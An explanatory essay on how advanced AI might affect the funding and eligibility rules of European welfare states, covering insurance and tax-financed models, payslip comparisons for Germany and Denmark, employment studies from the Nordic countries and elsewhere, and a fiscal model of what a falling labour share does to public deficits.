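# The European welfare state under advanced AI: which commitments survive and which need rebuilding

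## What European welfare states promise and who pays

A welfare state takes responsibility for its residents' living standards. It replaces income when people cannot earn, and it provides or pays for services such as health care. In 2025 the 27 countries of the European Union (EU) spent €5,183 billion on social protection benefits, or 27.5% of their gross domestic product (GDP), according to early estimates from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in EUbusiness' *EU social benefits expenditure up 5pct in 2025* (2026). Each country designs and funds its own system. These systems vary considerably, but nearly all are designed on the assumption that most adults work for pay. Much of the money comes from wages, many benefits depend on a record of paid work, and several others require recipients to look for work.

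Advanced AI puts that assumption in doubt because it could do much of the work people are now paid to do. Georgios Petropoulos, J. Scott Marcus and colleagues raised the question early, in *Digitalisation and European Welfare Systems* (2019), a volume from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. AI would disrupt some promises more than others, and it could affect the funding of a benefit differently from eligibility for it. People may still qualify for a benefit the state can no longer fund, or fail to qualify for one it could easily fund.

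### Insurance, taxes and mixtures

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced compulsory health insurance for industrial workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and pensions for old age and disability in 1889. The model named after him, social insurance, is compulsory, and contributions, usually a share of wages, earn a right to benefits. Employers and workers both pay into funds that have a fixed purpose and are separate from the general budget. Cash benefits tend to follow past pay, since the aim is to protect the standard of living workers have reached as well as to keep them out of poverty. Germany still uses this model, with separate branches for pensions, health, long-term care, unemployment and accidents at work. It has never relied on contributions alone. They cover most of the cost, but federal tax money tops up the pension and health funds, as Sozialpolitik aktuell's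 *Entwicklung der Beitragssätze in den Zweigen der Sozialversicherung 1995* notes.

The rival model is named after William Beveridge, who wrote a report on social insurance for the British government in 1942. He proposed flat-rate contributions in return for flat-rate benefits, but a "Beveridge system" now usually means one in which every resident has a right to the benefit or service and general taxes pay for it. Britain's National Health Service is the best-known example, and the Nordic countries went furthest in applying the principle. A Danish resident needs no contribution record to see a doctor or draw the basic state pension.

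Germany funds social protection mainly through contributions, which supplied 64.5% of the money in 2023, while government supplied 33.7%. Denmark relies mainly on government, which supplied 75.5%, with 19.7% coming from contributions. These shares come from Eustat's *Social Protection income indicators by country (horizontal %). 2023* (2025), the Basque statistics office's compilation of Eurostat data. Denmark is an extreme case even among its neighbours. In Sweden, employers alone provide 38.2% of social protection funding, a larger share than employers provide in Germany.

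Southern Europe mixes the two models. Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece built pensions and unemployment benefits on insurance, then added national health services for all residents in the 1970s and 1980s. Their nationwide minimum-income schemes came much later (Spain's began in 2020), so for a long time people with broken work records could rely on health care but not on income support. Pensions dominate spending. Italy spent 15.5% of GDP on them in 2022, the highest share in the EU, against an average of 12.2%, according to Eurostat's *Social protection statistics* (2025).

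In central and eastern Europe, governments rebuilt contribution-based insurance after 1989, and several added compulsory savings accounts to their pension systems. Czech employers and insured people together pay about 71% of the cost of social protection. The nominal split between employers and insured people varies widely across the region. Employers supply 75.9% of all receipts in Estonia, while insured people supply 63.7% in Romania. Either way, the contributions are part of the cost of employing someone. These countries also promise less. DREES's *In constant euros, social protection spending is stable on average in Europe*, from the French social ministry's statistics office, finds that northern and western countries put more of their resources into social protection than eastern ones.

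### Five commitments

Across these systems five commitments recur. Each has an aim, an entry rule that decides who may claim, and a source of money.

| Commitment | Aim | Usual entry rule | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing lost earnings | Protect a worker's living standard after job loss or illness | A minimum period of insured work | Social contributions |
| Pensions | Provide an income in old age, often in line with past pay | Age, plus years of contributions or of residence | Contributions of people now working, with taxes and some savings |
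| Minimum income | Keep every household above a floor | Household income and savings below a limit | Taxes |
| Services for all | Give access to health care, schooling and care whatever a person's income | Residence, or membership of a health insurer | Taxes, and contributions for health care in insurance countries |
| Help tied to a duty to seek work | Bring people back into employment | Registration as unemployed and proof of effort | Contributions and taxes |

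The entry rule for Germany's unemployment insurance can exclude people the scheme is meant to help, even when the fund has plenty of money. The scheme aims to replace part of a lost wage. Its replacement rate, the benefit as a percentage of the earnings it replaces, is 60% of previous net pay, or 67% for a parent. To qualify, a worker needs at least twelve months of insured work in the past thirty months. A freelance translator who loses her clients to a language model needs this support, but she gets nothing unless she has paid into the scheme, as some self-employed people may choose to do. Changing the entry rule would help her in a way that a new tax would not.

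Pensions can fail the other way round. Most European state pensions are pay-as-you-go, so contributions from current workers go straight to current retirees instead of into a savings fund. A retired bus driver with 45 years of contributions has met every condition, and automation can't change that, but her pension still depends on what other people earn this year.

Minimum income is a means-tested benefit, paid only to households whose income and savings fall below a limit. It requires no work record, so it covers people who don't qualify for social insurance. For claimants fit to work, it nearly always comes with activation, the rules and services that require and help them to look for a job or train. Activation is arguably a commitment in its own right, because the state promises claimants advice, job placement or training. But it can move people into work only if there are vacancies, which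 generous budgets and lenient rules cannot create.

Unlike other benefits, services provide treatment or teaching rather than money, and they have the weakest link to employment. Even in Germany, where most people belong to a health fund through their job, a patient's treatment depends on her illness, not on how much she has contributed.

### What the money buys and where it comes from

Old age took an estimated 41.5% of benefit spending in 2025, and sickness and health care 30.0%, according to EUbusiness. The full split is available for 2023, when old age and survivors' benefits, mostly pensions, made up 46.9%, health care 29.6%, families and children 8.7%, disability 7.1% and unemployment 3.9%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus relies on non-means-tested support in welfare mix, says Eurostat* (2025). That leaves just under 4% for housing and social exclusion, which includes minimum income.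 These statistics exclude schools, so they understate what states spend on services.

Unemployment benefit, the spending most obviously linked to AI taking jobs, is a small part of social protection, partly because the figures come from years when few people were out of work. In 2020, when the pandemic shrank GDP and increased claims, social protection spending in the EU rose by 3.6 percentage points to 31.4% of GDP, according to Eurostat, before falling back over the next two years. Still, three quarters of the spending goes on old age, survivors and health, needs that would exist whether or not AI took anyone's job. The main danger to these commitments is a fall in the revenue that funds them.

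Little of this spending is means-tested. Cash benefits made up 64.7% of spending in 2023, and means-tested cash only 6%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spent €4.6 trillion on social protection benefits in 2023*. Including means-tested services raises the EU average to 11%, compared with 25% in Ireland, according to the Irish statistics office's *Social Protection Expenditure in Ireland 2024* (2025). A country that wanted to rely on its minimum-income scheme instead of insurance would therefore be replacing a large part of the system with a small one.

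National totals for 2025 range from 32.4% of GDP in Austria, with Finland and France just behind, to 16.7% in Hungary, 13.8% in Malta and 11.7% in Ireland. The Irish figure is misleadingly low because multinational companies book large profits in Ireland, which inflates its GDP. Ireland's Central Statistics Office puts the country's 2024 spending at 12% of GDP but 22% of modified national income, a measure that removes much of this distortion.

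Employers supplied 35.1% of social protection receipts across the EU in 2023, insured people 21.0%, governments 40.8% and other sources the rest, according to Eustat. Contributions therefore cover about 56%. Pensioners and the self-employed pay some of this, but most of it falls on wages. The share from general government revenue had risen slowly, from 38.7% in 2012 to 41.2% in 2022, according to Eurostat, without changing the funding model.

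Wages are therefore the main tax base of European social insurance (a tax base is the income, spending or wealth that a tax or contribution falls on). The size of this base depends on how many people work and what they earn. For the economy as a whole, it depends on the labour share, which is the part of a country's value added that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If the labour share falls while the economy grows, contributions at unchanged rates grow more slowly than GDP.

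Ageing was straining these finances before AI entered the discussion. The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report projects that public spending on pensions, health, long-term care and education will rise from 24.4% of GDP in 2022 to 25.6% in 2070. In Germany, where the pressure comes sooner, the government's economic advisers expect total contribution rates to climb from 42.3% of contributory income to almost 50% by 2040 under current law (Sachverständigenrat, 2026).

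### A payslip in Germany and one in Denmark

A German employee without children who earns €51,944 a year, the provisional 2026 average for pension purposes, pays €11,298 in social insurance contributions as well as income tax. At the rates in Arbeitskammer's *Wichtige Sozialversicherungswerte auf einen Blick zum 1. Juli 2026* (2026), a rate sheet from an employees' chamber, she pays 9.3% of her gross wage into pension insurance (€4,831), 8.75% into health insurance at the average rate (€4,545), 2.4% into long-term care insurance (€1,247) and 1.3% into unemployment insurance (€675). Her employer pays another €10,986 on top of her wage. Her share is larger because childless workers pay a surcharge for long-term care insurance.

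Each contribution gives her a different kind of right. At the pension value in force since July 2026, a year at average pay adds €42.52 to her future monthly pension. Forty-five such years would give her €1,913.40 a month before deductions, or about 44% of today's average gross earnings. Unemployment benefit is also proportional to her former wage. In health insurance, by contrast, a colleague on half her salary pays half as much for the same treatment, and a spouse with an income of up to €565 a month is covered free. Income tax gives her no personal right, but helps to fund minimum income, schools and the federal subsidies to the insurance funds.

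Unlike higher earners, she pays contributions on every euro she earns. Monthly pay above €8,450 is exempt from pension and unemployment contributions, and pay above €5,812.50 is exempt from health and care contributions. The government will raise the pension and health ceilings in 2027, as ntv's *Gutverdiener zahlen ab 2027 höhere Sozialbeiträge* (2026) reported. If AI shifted more of the wage bill to a few very high earners, part of it would rise above these ceilings and become exempt from contributions.

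A Danish employee earning 500,000 kroner a year (roughly €67,000) makes only one social security contribution of the German type. She pays 1,188 kroner a year into ATP, a small supplementary pension, and her employer adds 2,376 kroner, according to PwC's *Other taxes* (2026). She then pays an 8% "labour market contribution" on the rest, about 39,900 kroner, which works as a tax and earns her no separate benefit. She owes income tax on the remaining 458,900 kroner or so, after allowances. Most of this tax goes to her municipality, as Øresunddirekt's *Danish income tax* explains. Workers who commute from Sweden pay a municipal rate of 25%, and residents pay close to that. The state takes a further 12.01%. Her income is below the state's higher brackets, which begin at 641,200 kroner after the labour market contribution, according to *Bottom, middle, top and additional top-bracket tax*, the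 2026 guide from Skat, the tax authority.

In return she gets health care, schooling for her children and a basic state pension that grows with her years of residence, and she would get these even if she had never held a job. Unemployment insurance is separate and voluntary, and to get it she joins a fund and pays a membership fee.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares such payslips by dividing up what an employer spends on a single worker at average full-time pay. The take-home figures here are calculated from the 2025 taxes and contributions in the OECD's *Overview*.

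| Per 100 of labour cost, 2025 | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 14.2 | 35.1 |
| Worker's contributions | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| Employer's contributions | 17.3 | 0.7 |
| Take-home pay | 50.7 | 64.2 |

The OECD evidently treats Denmark's labour market contribution as income tax, since it records no employee contributions there. The Danish figure also somewhat overstates take-home pay, because most Danish employees save in occupational pension funds under collective agreements and the OECD leaves out payments that it does not class as taxes.

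A tax-financed welfare state therefore still depends on wages. Suppose both women lose their jobs to software and never find another. The German worker draws insurance benefit for a limited time, usually up to a year if she is under 50, and then falls back on means-tested support, while her pension largely stops growing. The Danish worker keeps her full claim to health care and goes on building up her basic pension. But the Danish state loses the 35.8 kroner it collected from every 100 her employer spent on her, much as German funds and tax offices lose 49.3 euros from every 100. Both countries may recover some of this by taxing the employer's higher profits, but they tax profits at lower rates than these.

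## How AI could change work in Europe: three cases

The hardest case for a welfare state is a worker who loses her job to software and never finds another, and nobody knows how common such workers will be. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites two very different forecasts from 2025. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Because the forecasts differ so much, it is safer to test each welfare commitment against several outcomes than to plan for one.

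### Three cases and how to tell them apart

The mildest case is temporary displacement, in which many people lose jobs but most find others within a few years. For example, a call centre might close and its staff might spend a year unemployed or retraining before moving into care work or retail.

Under a falling labour share, most people still work, but a growing part of income goes to capital. Suppose an economy grows by 20% over ten years and nobody loses a job, but the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Total pay is then the same as at the start, since 50% of 120 equals 60% of 100, and the owners of capital have received all the growth.

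The most severe case is a lasting loss of paid work, in which a large part of the working-age population cannot earn a living wage again. Some would have no job and others would have jobs that pay too little to live on, so a count of people in work would understate the problem.

| What to look at | Temporary displacement | Falling labour share | Lasting loss of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people in work | Dips, then recovers | Roughly stable | Falls and stays down |
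| Time out of work | Mostly months, sometimes a few years | Little change | Long, and many people stop looking |
| Pay | Some people earn less in their new job | Grows more slowly than output per worker | Too low to live on for many |
| Labour share | Little lasting change | Falls year after year | Falls steeply |

Temporary displacement and a lasting loss of work look alike at first, because both begin with fewer openings and more people out of work. A government can tell them apart by how many displaced workers have found a job at similar pay two or three years later, but waiting for that evidence delays its response. The unemployment rate is a poor guide in the meantime, since it leaves out people who have given up looking. Recessions can also produce the same early signs, so most researchers compare occupations that AI can affect a lot with occupations that it can't.

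Participants at a Brussels workshop in June 2026 ranked four signals as most worth tracking: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and the labour share of GDP (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026, *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*). Junior vacancies should change early in any of the cases where jobs are lost. Only the labour share would show income shifting to capital while employment holds up.

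A country could move gradually from one case to the next. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), summarises work by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu that suggests how. Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into tasks that people can do remotely and tasks that need someone physically present. AI takes over remote tasks, and the displaced workers move into physical ones. Wages may rise at first because the economy as a whole has become more productive. But if the number of kitchens, workshops and delivery vans stays fixed, each extra worker adds less output, and wages eventually fall.

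The first people to move to new jobs would be displaced temporarily. Those who came later would find jobs on worse terms, while the owners of AI systems and of the scarce vans and workshops would take more of the income. If robots then took over physical tasks too, pay could fall below a living wage for many, and retraining would help little because the occupations people retrained for would also be shrinking. But in Kording and Marinescu's account, physical limits can also slow this process, so that wages level off instead of collapsing.

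### What AI can do and who uses it

By late 2026 the best AI systems match or exceed human experts at many kinds of work done on a screen, including much programming, research and writing. They increasingly work as agents, planning and carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026), in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, warn that agents could extend the risk of displacement to complex occupations considered safe in earlier estimates. However, a system may still fail at a task that looks no harder than one it does easily, and much work requires a person to be physically present.

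AI use varies widely across Europe. According to Goodger and colleagues, the share of firms using AI ranges from below 5% in Romania to over 40% in Denmark. *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* (Schaefer, 2026) cites figures for workers from the Centre for Economic Policy Research. In early 2026, 35.6% of workers in Sweden and the Netherlands used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 28.1% in France, 25.6% in Italy and 43% in the United States.

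Much of this use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but the executives, including those who didn't use it themselves, averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

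Exposure estimates measure how far AI could in principle do or assist with the tasks in a job. Goodger and colleagues calculated exposure for 26 EU countries from a 2024 household survey with 700,000 observations. They also measured complementarity, to separate workers AI would probably help from those it could replace. About two thirds of workers in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Denmark are in highly exposed jobs, compared with fewer than half in Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia. Greece and Italy have lower exposure than the richest countries but a worse mix. 34% of Greek and 32% of Italian workers are exposed and likely to lose out, while only 19% are likely to benefit. Women face more harmful exposure than men because more of them do clerical work. The highest earners are the most exposed and the most likely to gain.

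These classifications depend heavily on the method. Schaefer reports a study by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that also finds a high potential for automation in Greece and Italy. But it puts Luxembourg and the Netherlands among the countries with many jobs that could grow, whereas Goodger and colleagues put them among those with many workers at risk. Exposure also does not predict job losses very well. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, note that in 2022, 38% of employees covered by social insurance in Germany worked in occupations where technology of any kind could do at least 70% of the tasks. Employment in these occupations had tended to grow more slowly than in others, but it had not shrunk.

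### What has happened to jobs so far

Economists have found little sign that AI is reducing the total number of jobs in Europe. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Because firms that adopt AI may already have been doing well, the study used adoption rates among comparable American firms to isolate AI's effect on European ones. AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment in the firms that used it, at least in the short run.

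Denmark offers the most detailed evidence, because researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of everyone's job and pay. It is also a good place to look for early effects, since AI adoption is the highest in the EU and employers can hire and fire cheaply. Two teams have used such records and reached different conclusions.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accountants, journalists and software developers. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2%. Young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't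 drive the decline, since they hired and shed staff much like the others.

In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) did find an effect on firms. The three economists, from Denmark's central bank, linked official surveys of about 4,000 firms to monthly records covering some 800,000 workers from 2018 to 2025. They compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Over two years, employment at the adopters fell about 8% below its earlier trend, while average wages did not change. The firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. The shortfall was concentrated among workers under 30, the highly educated and people in occupations highly exposed to AI.

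The results may differ partly because the central bank economists had another year of data. They also counted AI of every kind, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked about chatbots. The 8% calls for some caution because it is a gap relative to each firm's own trend before 2023. A firm that recruited unusually fast after the pandemic could fall below its trend even if AI had no effect. Bonin and colleagues also saw no effect on total Danish employment. Firms that never adopted AI grew, and people whom the adopters would once have hired apparently found work elsewhere.

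In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate AI's effect on Swedish job vacancies from that of higher interest rates. The Swedish central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Using 4.6 million job advertisements, they showed that the general fall in vacancies began with the rate rise. The additional fall after ChatGPT in occupations highly exposed to AI was small and statistically uncertain.

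Employment records showed a more worrying result for young people. By early 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The relative fall was 4.9% for people aged 26–30, while employment of workers over 50 rose 1.3%. Total employment was broadly stable. Lodefalk and colleagues could not see which employers used AI, and Swedish law gives longer-serving staff more protection in layoffs, which could explain part of the age gap. However, the gap widened quickly in 2024 and 2025, long after interest rates had begun to rise.

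The same pattern is much harder to find in neighbouring countries. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) tracked all private-sector employment in Norway until February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by almost the same amount in the most exposed occupations (0.1%) as in the least exposed (0.3%). Young software developers had lost ground, but it was not clear that young people across the most exposed occupations had. Another Norwegian study, by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono, found small, statistically insignificant effects. Iacono told Norwegian SciTech News (*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, 2026) that it was too early to know whether AI would make it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations. Finnish researchers who applied the method used in Sweden found no effect.

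Ireland looks more like Sweden. Its Department of Finance reported much weaker job growth over two years in the sectors most at risk from AI, with young workers affected most, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*. Employment in finance and in information technology still grew by around 4%.

The gap is wider in the United States and is growing. By June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, according to a research update carried by The Living Library. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Here too, employers mostly cut hiring, and there is no economy-wide displacement.

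### A German projection and an IMF exercise

Studies of the past few years can't show what happens once firms have reorganised around AI. Zika and colleagues, most of them at the German employment agency's research institute, the IAB, tried to project this for Germany over fifteen years. They compared a scenario with strong AI adoption to a reference scenario that continues existing trends. By the fifteenth year, the AI scenario lacks about 790,000 jobs that exist in the reference scenario and has about 790,000 others instead. Its economic growth is on average 0.8 percentage points a year higher.

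AI adds around 50,000 net jobs in the first year, while firms build data centres and prepare their data. By the fifth year employment is almost 100,000 lower than it would have been without AI, and by the tenth about 80,000 lower. Business services, which include call centres and secretarial work, end up with 120,000 fewer people, and information technology with 110,000 more. The losses fall mainly on highly qualified specialists and experts, unlike the losses from earlier waves of software.

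The projection appears to show modest, temporary displacement, but this result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They assumed that AI raises productivity across the economy by 10% over fifteen years, or about 0.6% a year, and by at most 20% in the industries that adopt it fastest. They also assumed that new AI-based products and services raise demand by up to 25% in some industries, and this added demand creates most of the new jobs. Zika and colleagues warn that the effect on employment would be clearly more negative if German firms fail to develop such products. Past experience guided their assumptions, because new technologies have seldom replaced all the work they could and employment has often grown. The projection therefore shows that a balanced outcome is possible under those assumptions, but it isn't evidence that AI will behave like earlier technologies, because the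 researchers largely assumed that it would.

The IMF started from a much stronger assumption about AI. In December 2025 it brought together about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts in AI and economics. Barhoumi and colleagues, who published the results in April 2026, asked them to assume that AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. The participants then considered two five-year paths that differed in how quickly AI spread through the economy.

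On the "baseline" path, regulation, public resistance, skill shortages and a lack of infrastructure make AI adoption slow and uneven. Unions, licensing rules and political protection give older workers more job security. Younger workers face a higher risk of losing their jobs to AI, and some people stop looking for work. On the "runaway" path, firms automate quickly across the economy, many people lose their jobs early on, and a few large AI companies gain a great deal of economic power.

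The participants expected insurance linked to employment to work less well on the runaway path because there would be fewer jobs. Fewer people could build up the work record it requires, and more would need help as total wages fell. Higher pay for the remaining workers would not fully make up for this. The participants therefore favoured benefits less closely tied to formal employment, and for a few of the more extreme outcomes they considered a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

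This was a structured discussion among experts that assigned no probabilities, and its conclusions depended largely on what it assumed about AI capability. It is useful because it separates capability from adoption. The same technology led to gradual pressure on one path and a crisis on the other, so AI's capabilities alone are not enough to predict which of the three cases a country will face.

### Does "no job loss yet" mean "no threat"?

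Stable employment could last, partly because AI creates tasks as well as removing them. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work. Slow adoption also helps, because an economy can absorb gradual change as people retire and change jobs. In Germany, the number of people in work would fall by about 900,000 between 2023 and 2040 even without a surge in AI, mainly because of ageing, so many displaced workers would be looking for jobs in a country short of staff.

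Pietro Valetto, who researches AI exposure at the European Policy Centre, told Schaefer that Europe also has slower hiring and firing than the United States, and unions that can slow a crisis down. This protects people who already have a job but may make things worse for those without one. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where employment protection was stricter. In Denmark, firms can dismiss staff fairly easily, yet those that adopted AI still adjusted by hiring less, which suggests that hiring can fall even without strict protection.

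Layoff figures do not include graduates who cannot find a job. In a country like Germany, these graduates may also be missing from unemployment insurance claims, because they have not worked long enough to qualify. Job losses of this kind could do a lot of damage before it appeared in the usual figures.

The inference also overlooks the case in which most people keep their jobs but the labour share falls. Employment figures cannot rule this out. If output per worker rises by 4% at firms that adopt AI, as Aldasoro and colleagues estimate, and pay there stays flat, as both Danish teams found, a labour share of 60% at such a firm would fall to about 57.7%. These results come from different firms, and Bonin and colleagues caution that their method can miss some changes in wages, so the calculation is a reason to watch the labour share but does not prove that it is falling.

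Stable employment is stronger evidence against a lasting loss of work, but it quickly becomes outdated. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in December 2024 and the Swedish employment data in mid-2025. They mostly describe people using chatbots, before agents that can complete long tasks became common. Adoption can also speed up. A survey cited by Zika and colleagues found that the share of German firms using AI rose from 13% to 27% in one year. Europe has seen nothing like the unemployment Amodei predicted, though his five-year forecast runs until 2030. Governments have good reason to think they still have time, but they can't estimate how much from this evidence.

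They may not find out quickly, because the statistics are weak. Even basic adoption figures vary widely. Hernæs and Kostøl cite two sources on the share of Norwegian firms using AI in 2025, one giving 30% and the other 55%. Most such figures rely on firms and workers reporting their own use, as Goodger and Wierzbicka point out, while the companies that sell AI hold the detailed records and have an interest in making its spread look inevitable.

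## Paying for welfare from wages

A government's finances can get worse even while its economy grows and everyone keeps a job. *AI and the Economy* (2026) sets out the usual view that AI makes the economy more productive, so at unchanged tax rates the state collects more from incomes, profits and sales, and can afford more public services. The state probably would collect more, but spending on pensions, hospitals and schools tends to grow along with the economy. If labour's share of income falls, revenue may not keep up with that spending.

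In the earlier example, the economy grows by 20% while its labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Suppose the government takes 37% of what workers earn and 19.6% of what owners of capital earn, the EU averages. At the start it collects 22.2 from pay of 60 and 7.8 from capital income of 40, or 30 in total. Ten years later pay is still 60, capital income has risen to 60, and the government collects 34. Revenue has grown by 13%, while the economy has grown by 20%. If spending started at 30 and kept pace with the economy, it is now 36, and a balanced budget has turned into a deficit of 2.

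This argument has three premises: governments tax labour more heavily than capital, automation lowers labour's share of income, and public spending does not shrink relative to the economy.

### The deficit as a sum

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated how large the effect could be in each EU country. The four economists begin with an identity for the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest on public debt. Every term is a share of the country's value added:

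> deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − everything else

"Public services" here means education, health care, social work, public administration and defence. "Everything else" is the remaining taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of value added, so they assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow at the same rate as the economy.

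| Input for the EU as a whole, 2023 | % |
|---|---|
| Labour share of value added | 51.9 |
| Average tax rate on labour, including social contributions | 37.0 |
| Average tax rate on capital income | 19.6 |
| Average tax rate on private consumption | 19.6 |
| Public services as a share of value added | 18.3 |

Labour and capital receive almost equal shares of income, but taxes and contributions on labour bring in 19.2% of value added and taxes on capital only 9.4%. (It is a coincidence that the rates on capital and consumption are the same.)

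Since tax rates stay fixed, only two things can change the deficit:

> change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour share

The 0.174 is the 17.4-percentage-point gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, so the state loses 17.4 cents when a euro of income moves from a worker to an owner of capital. The other factor is above one because public services are exempt from consumption tax in the model. If they take up a larger share of the economy, the state spends more and also collects less consumption tax relative to the economy's size.

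### From tasks to a deficit

To explain how automation changes the two shares, Bastani and colleagues model a market sector and a public-service sector, each of which produces output by completing a list of tasks. Machines can do the tasks up to a certain point on the list, and only people can do the rest. AI moves that point further along. For example, a hospital might use software to write its appointment letters while nurses continue to wash patients.

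In the model, a machine initially does a task for 20% less than a worker, so employers automate every task they can. Every task receives an equal share of spending, so the share of a sector's income that goes to capital equals the share of its tasks that machines do. Under this assumption, national statistics imply that machines already do about 54% of tasks in the EU's market sector and 22% in its public services. If machines take over another 5 percentage points of market-sector tasks, labour's share of that sector's income falls by 5 points.

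In the model, wages still rise a little. Automation lowers production costs, and part of the saving goes to workers because firms compete for a fixed number of them and can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price. Workers whose tasks disappear move to other tasks at the going wage, so nobody becomes unemployed. The model therefore describes the case in which the labour share falls but people keep working.

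In the benchmark scenario, which is illustrative and has no date, machines take over another 5 percentage points of market tasks and another 2.5 points of public-service tasks. For comparison, the labour share of companies worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012, and AI might produce a similar fall much faster.

The main result is that the deficit rises by about 0.79 points of value added. The market sector makes up 81.7% of value added, so a 5-point shift from labour to capital there moves 4.1 points of the total. Public services make up the other 18.3%, and a 2.5-point shift there moves a little under 0.5 points. Together, about 4.5 points of value added move from labour to capital, and multiplying that by the tax gap of 17.4% gives the increase in the deficit.

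Changes in spending on public services add 0.09 points. With rounding, the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added, while the economy grows by 12%. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so revenue from the two taxes together grows by roughly 9.5%. The increase in the deficit is about two thirds of the rise in age-related spending that the European Commission expects between 2022 and 2070. It would come on top of the cost of ageing, but would hardly be enough by itself to bankrupt a welfare state.

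Countries that finance welfare through separate insurance funds could struggle more than the total suggests. On these EU-wide figures, contributions at unchanged rates would grow by 2.8%, in line with pay, while spending on public services would grow by about 13%. If German health funds' costs rose as quickly, the average contribution rate would have to rise from 17.5% of wages to about 19.2%, unless the federal government topped up the funds. The government could use its extra revenue from profits for that, but the transfer would not be automatic.

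### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol argued that city budgets would keep rising because schools and hospitals have little scope to become more productive. A car factory that produces twice as many cars per worker can pay higher wages without raising its prices. A school can't easily teach twice as many children per teacher, yet it has to raise pay too, or its teachers will leave for better-paid work. Through this process, known as the Baumol effect, teaching becomes more expensive relative to cars even if schools are no worse at it than before.

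Public services can become more expensive relative to private goods if AI transforms offices but leaves care homes much as they are. In Bastani and colleagues' model, this effect accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.87 points. One reason is that the relative cost of a unit of public services rises by only 1.5%, because wages rise by just 2.8%, machines do some public-service tasks, and automation spreads there too. The other reason is that demand falls as the cost rises. Bastani and colleagues assume, from estimates for 17 European countries, that a 1% rise in the relative cost of public services reduces the quantity people want, relative to private goods, by 0.67%. Relative spending therefore rises by about 0.33% for each 1% rise in cost, so a 1.5% rise increases public services' share of the economy by less than 0.1 points.

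The effect would be larger if demand for health care and education rose faster than income. Bastani and colleagues assume that it rises in step with income, but cite evidence that health spending in the United States has taken a growing share as incomes have risen. A bigger cost advantage for machines matters less. With an initial saving of 30% instead of 20%, the total increase in the deficit is 0.92 points.

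### Can the state just spend less of the gain?

The calculation so far assumes that public services grow by 11.3%, as much as people would demand if they paid the full cost themselves. Bastani and colleagues compare this with a government that freezes services in real terms, providing the same number of school places, operations and hours of care as before. The deficit then falls by 1.54 points of value added. Public services shrink by about 2 points as a share of the economy, which saves 2.45 points. The tax base still erodes, slightly more than when services grow, because more of the economy is in the market sector, where the labour share is lower. This erosion costs 0.91 points.

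| New automation, market / public services (points) | Economic growth if services follow demand | Deficit if services follow demand | Deficit if services stay frozen | Growth in services that leaves the deficit unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 | 2.2% | +0.17 | −0.31 | 1.3% |
| 5 / 2.5 | 12.3% | +0.87 | −1.54 | 7.3% |
| 10 / 5 | 28.0% | +1.77 | −3.11 | 16.6% |

The last column is probably the most useful for a finance minister. In the benchmark, she could expand public services by 7.3% without raising any tax rate or borrowing more. Automation therefore helps pay for the welfare state, and people could have more health care and schooling than today, though less than they would want in a country that is 12% richer.

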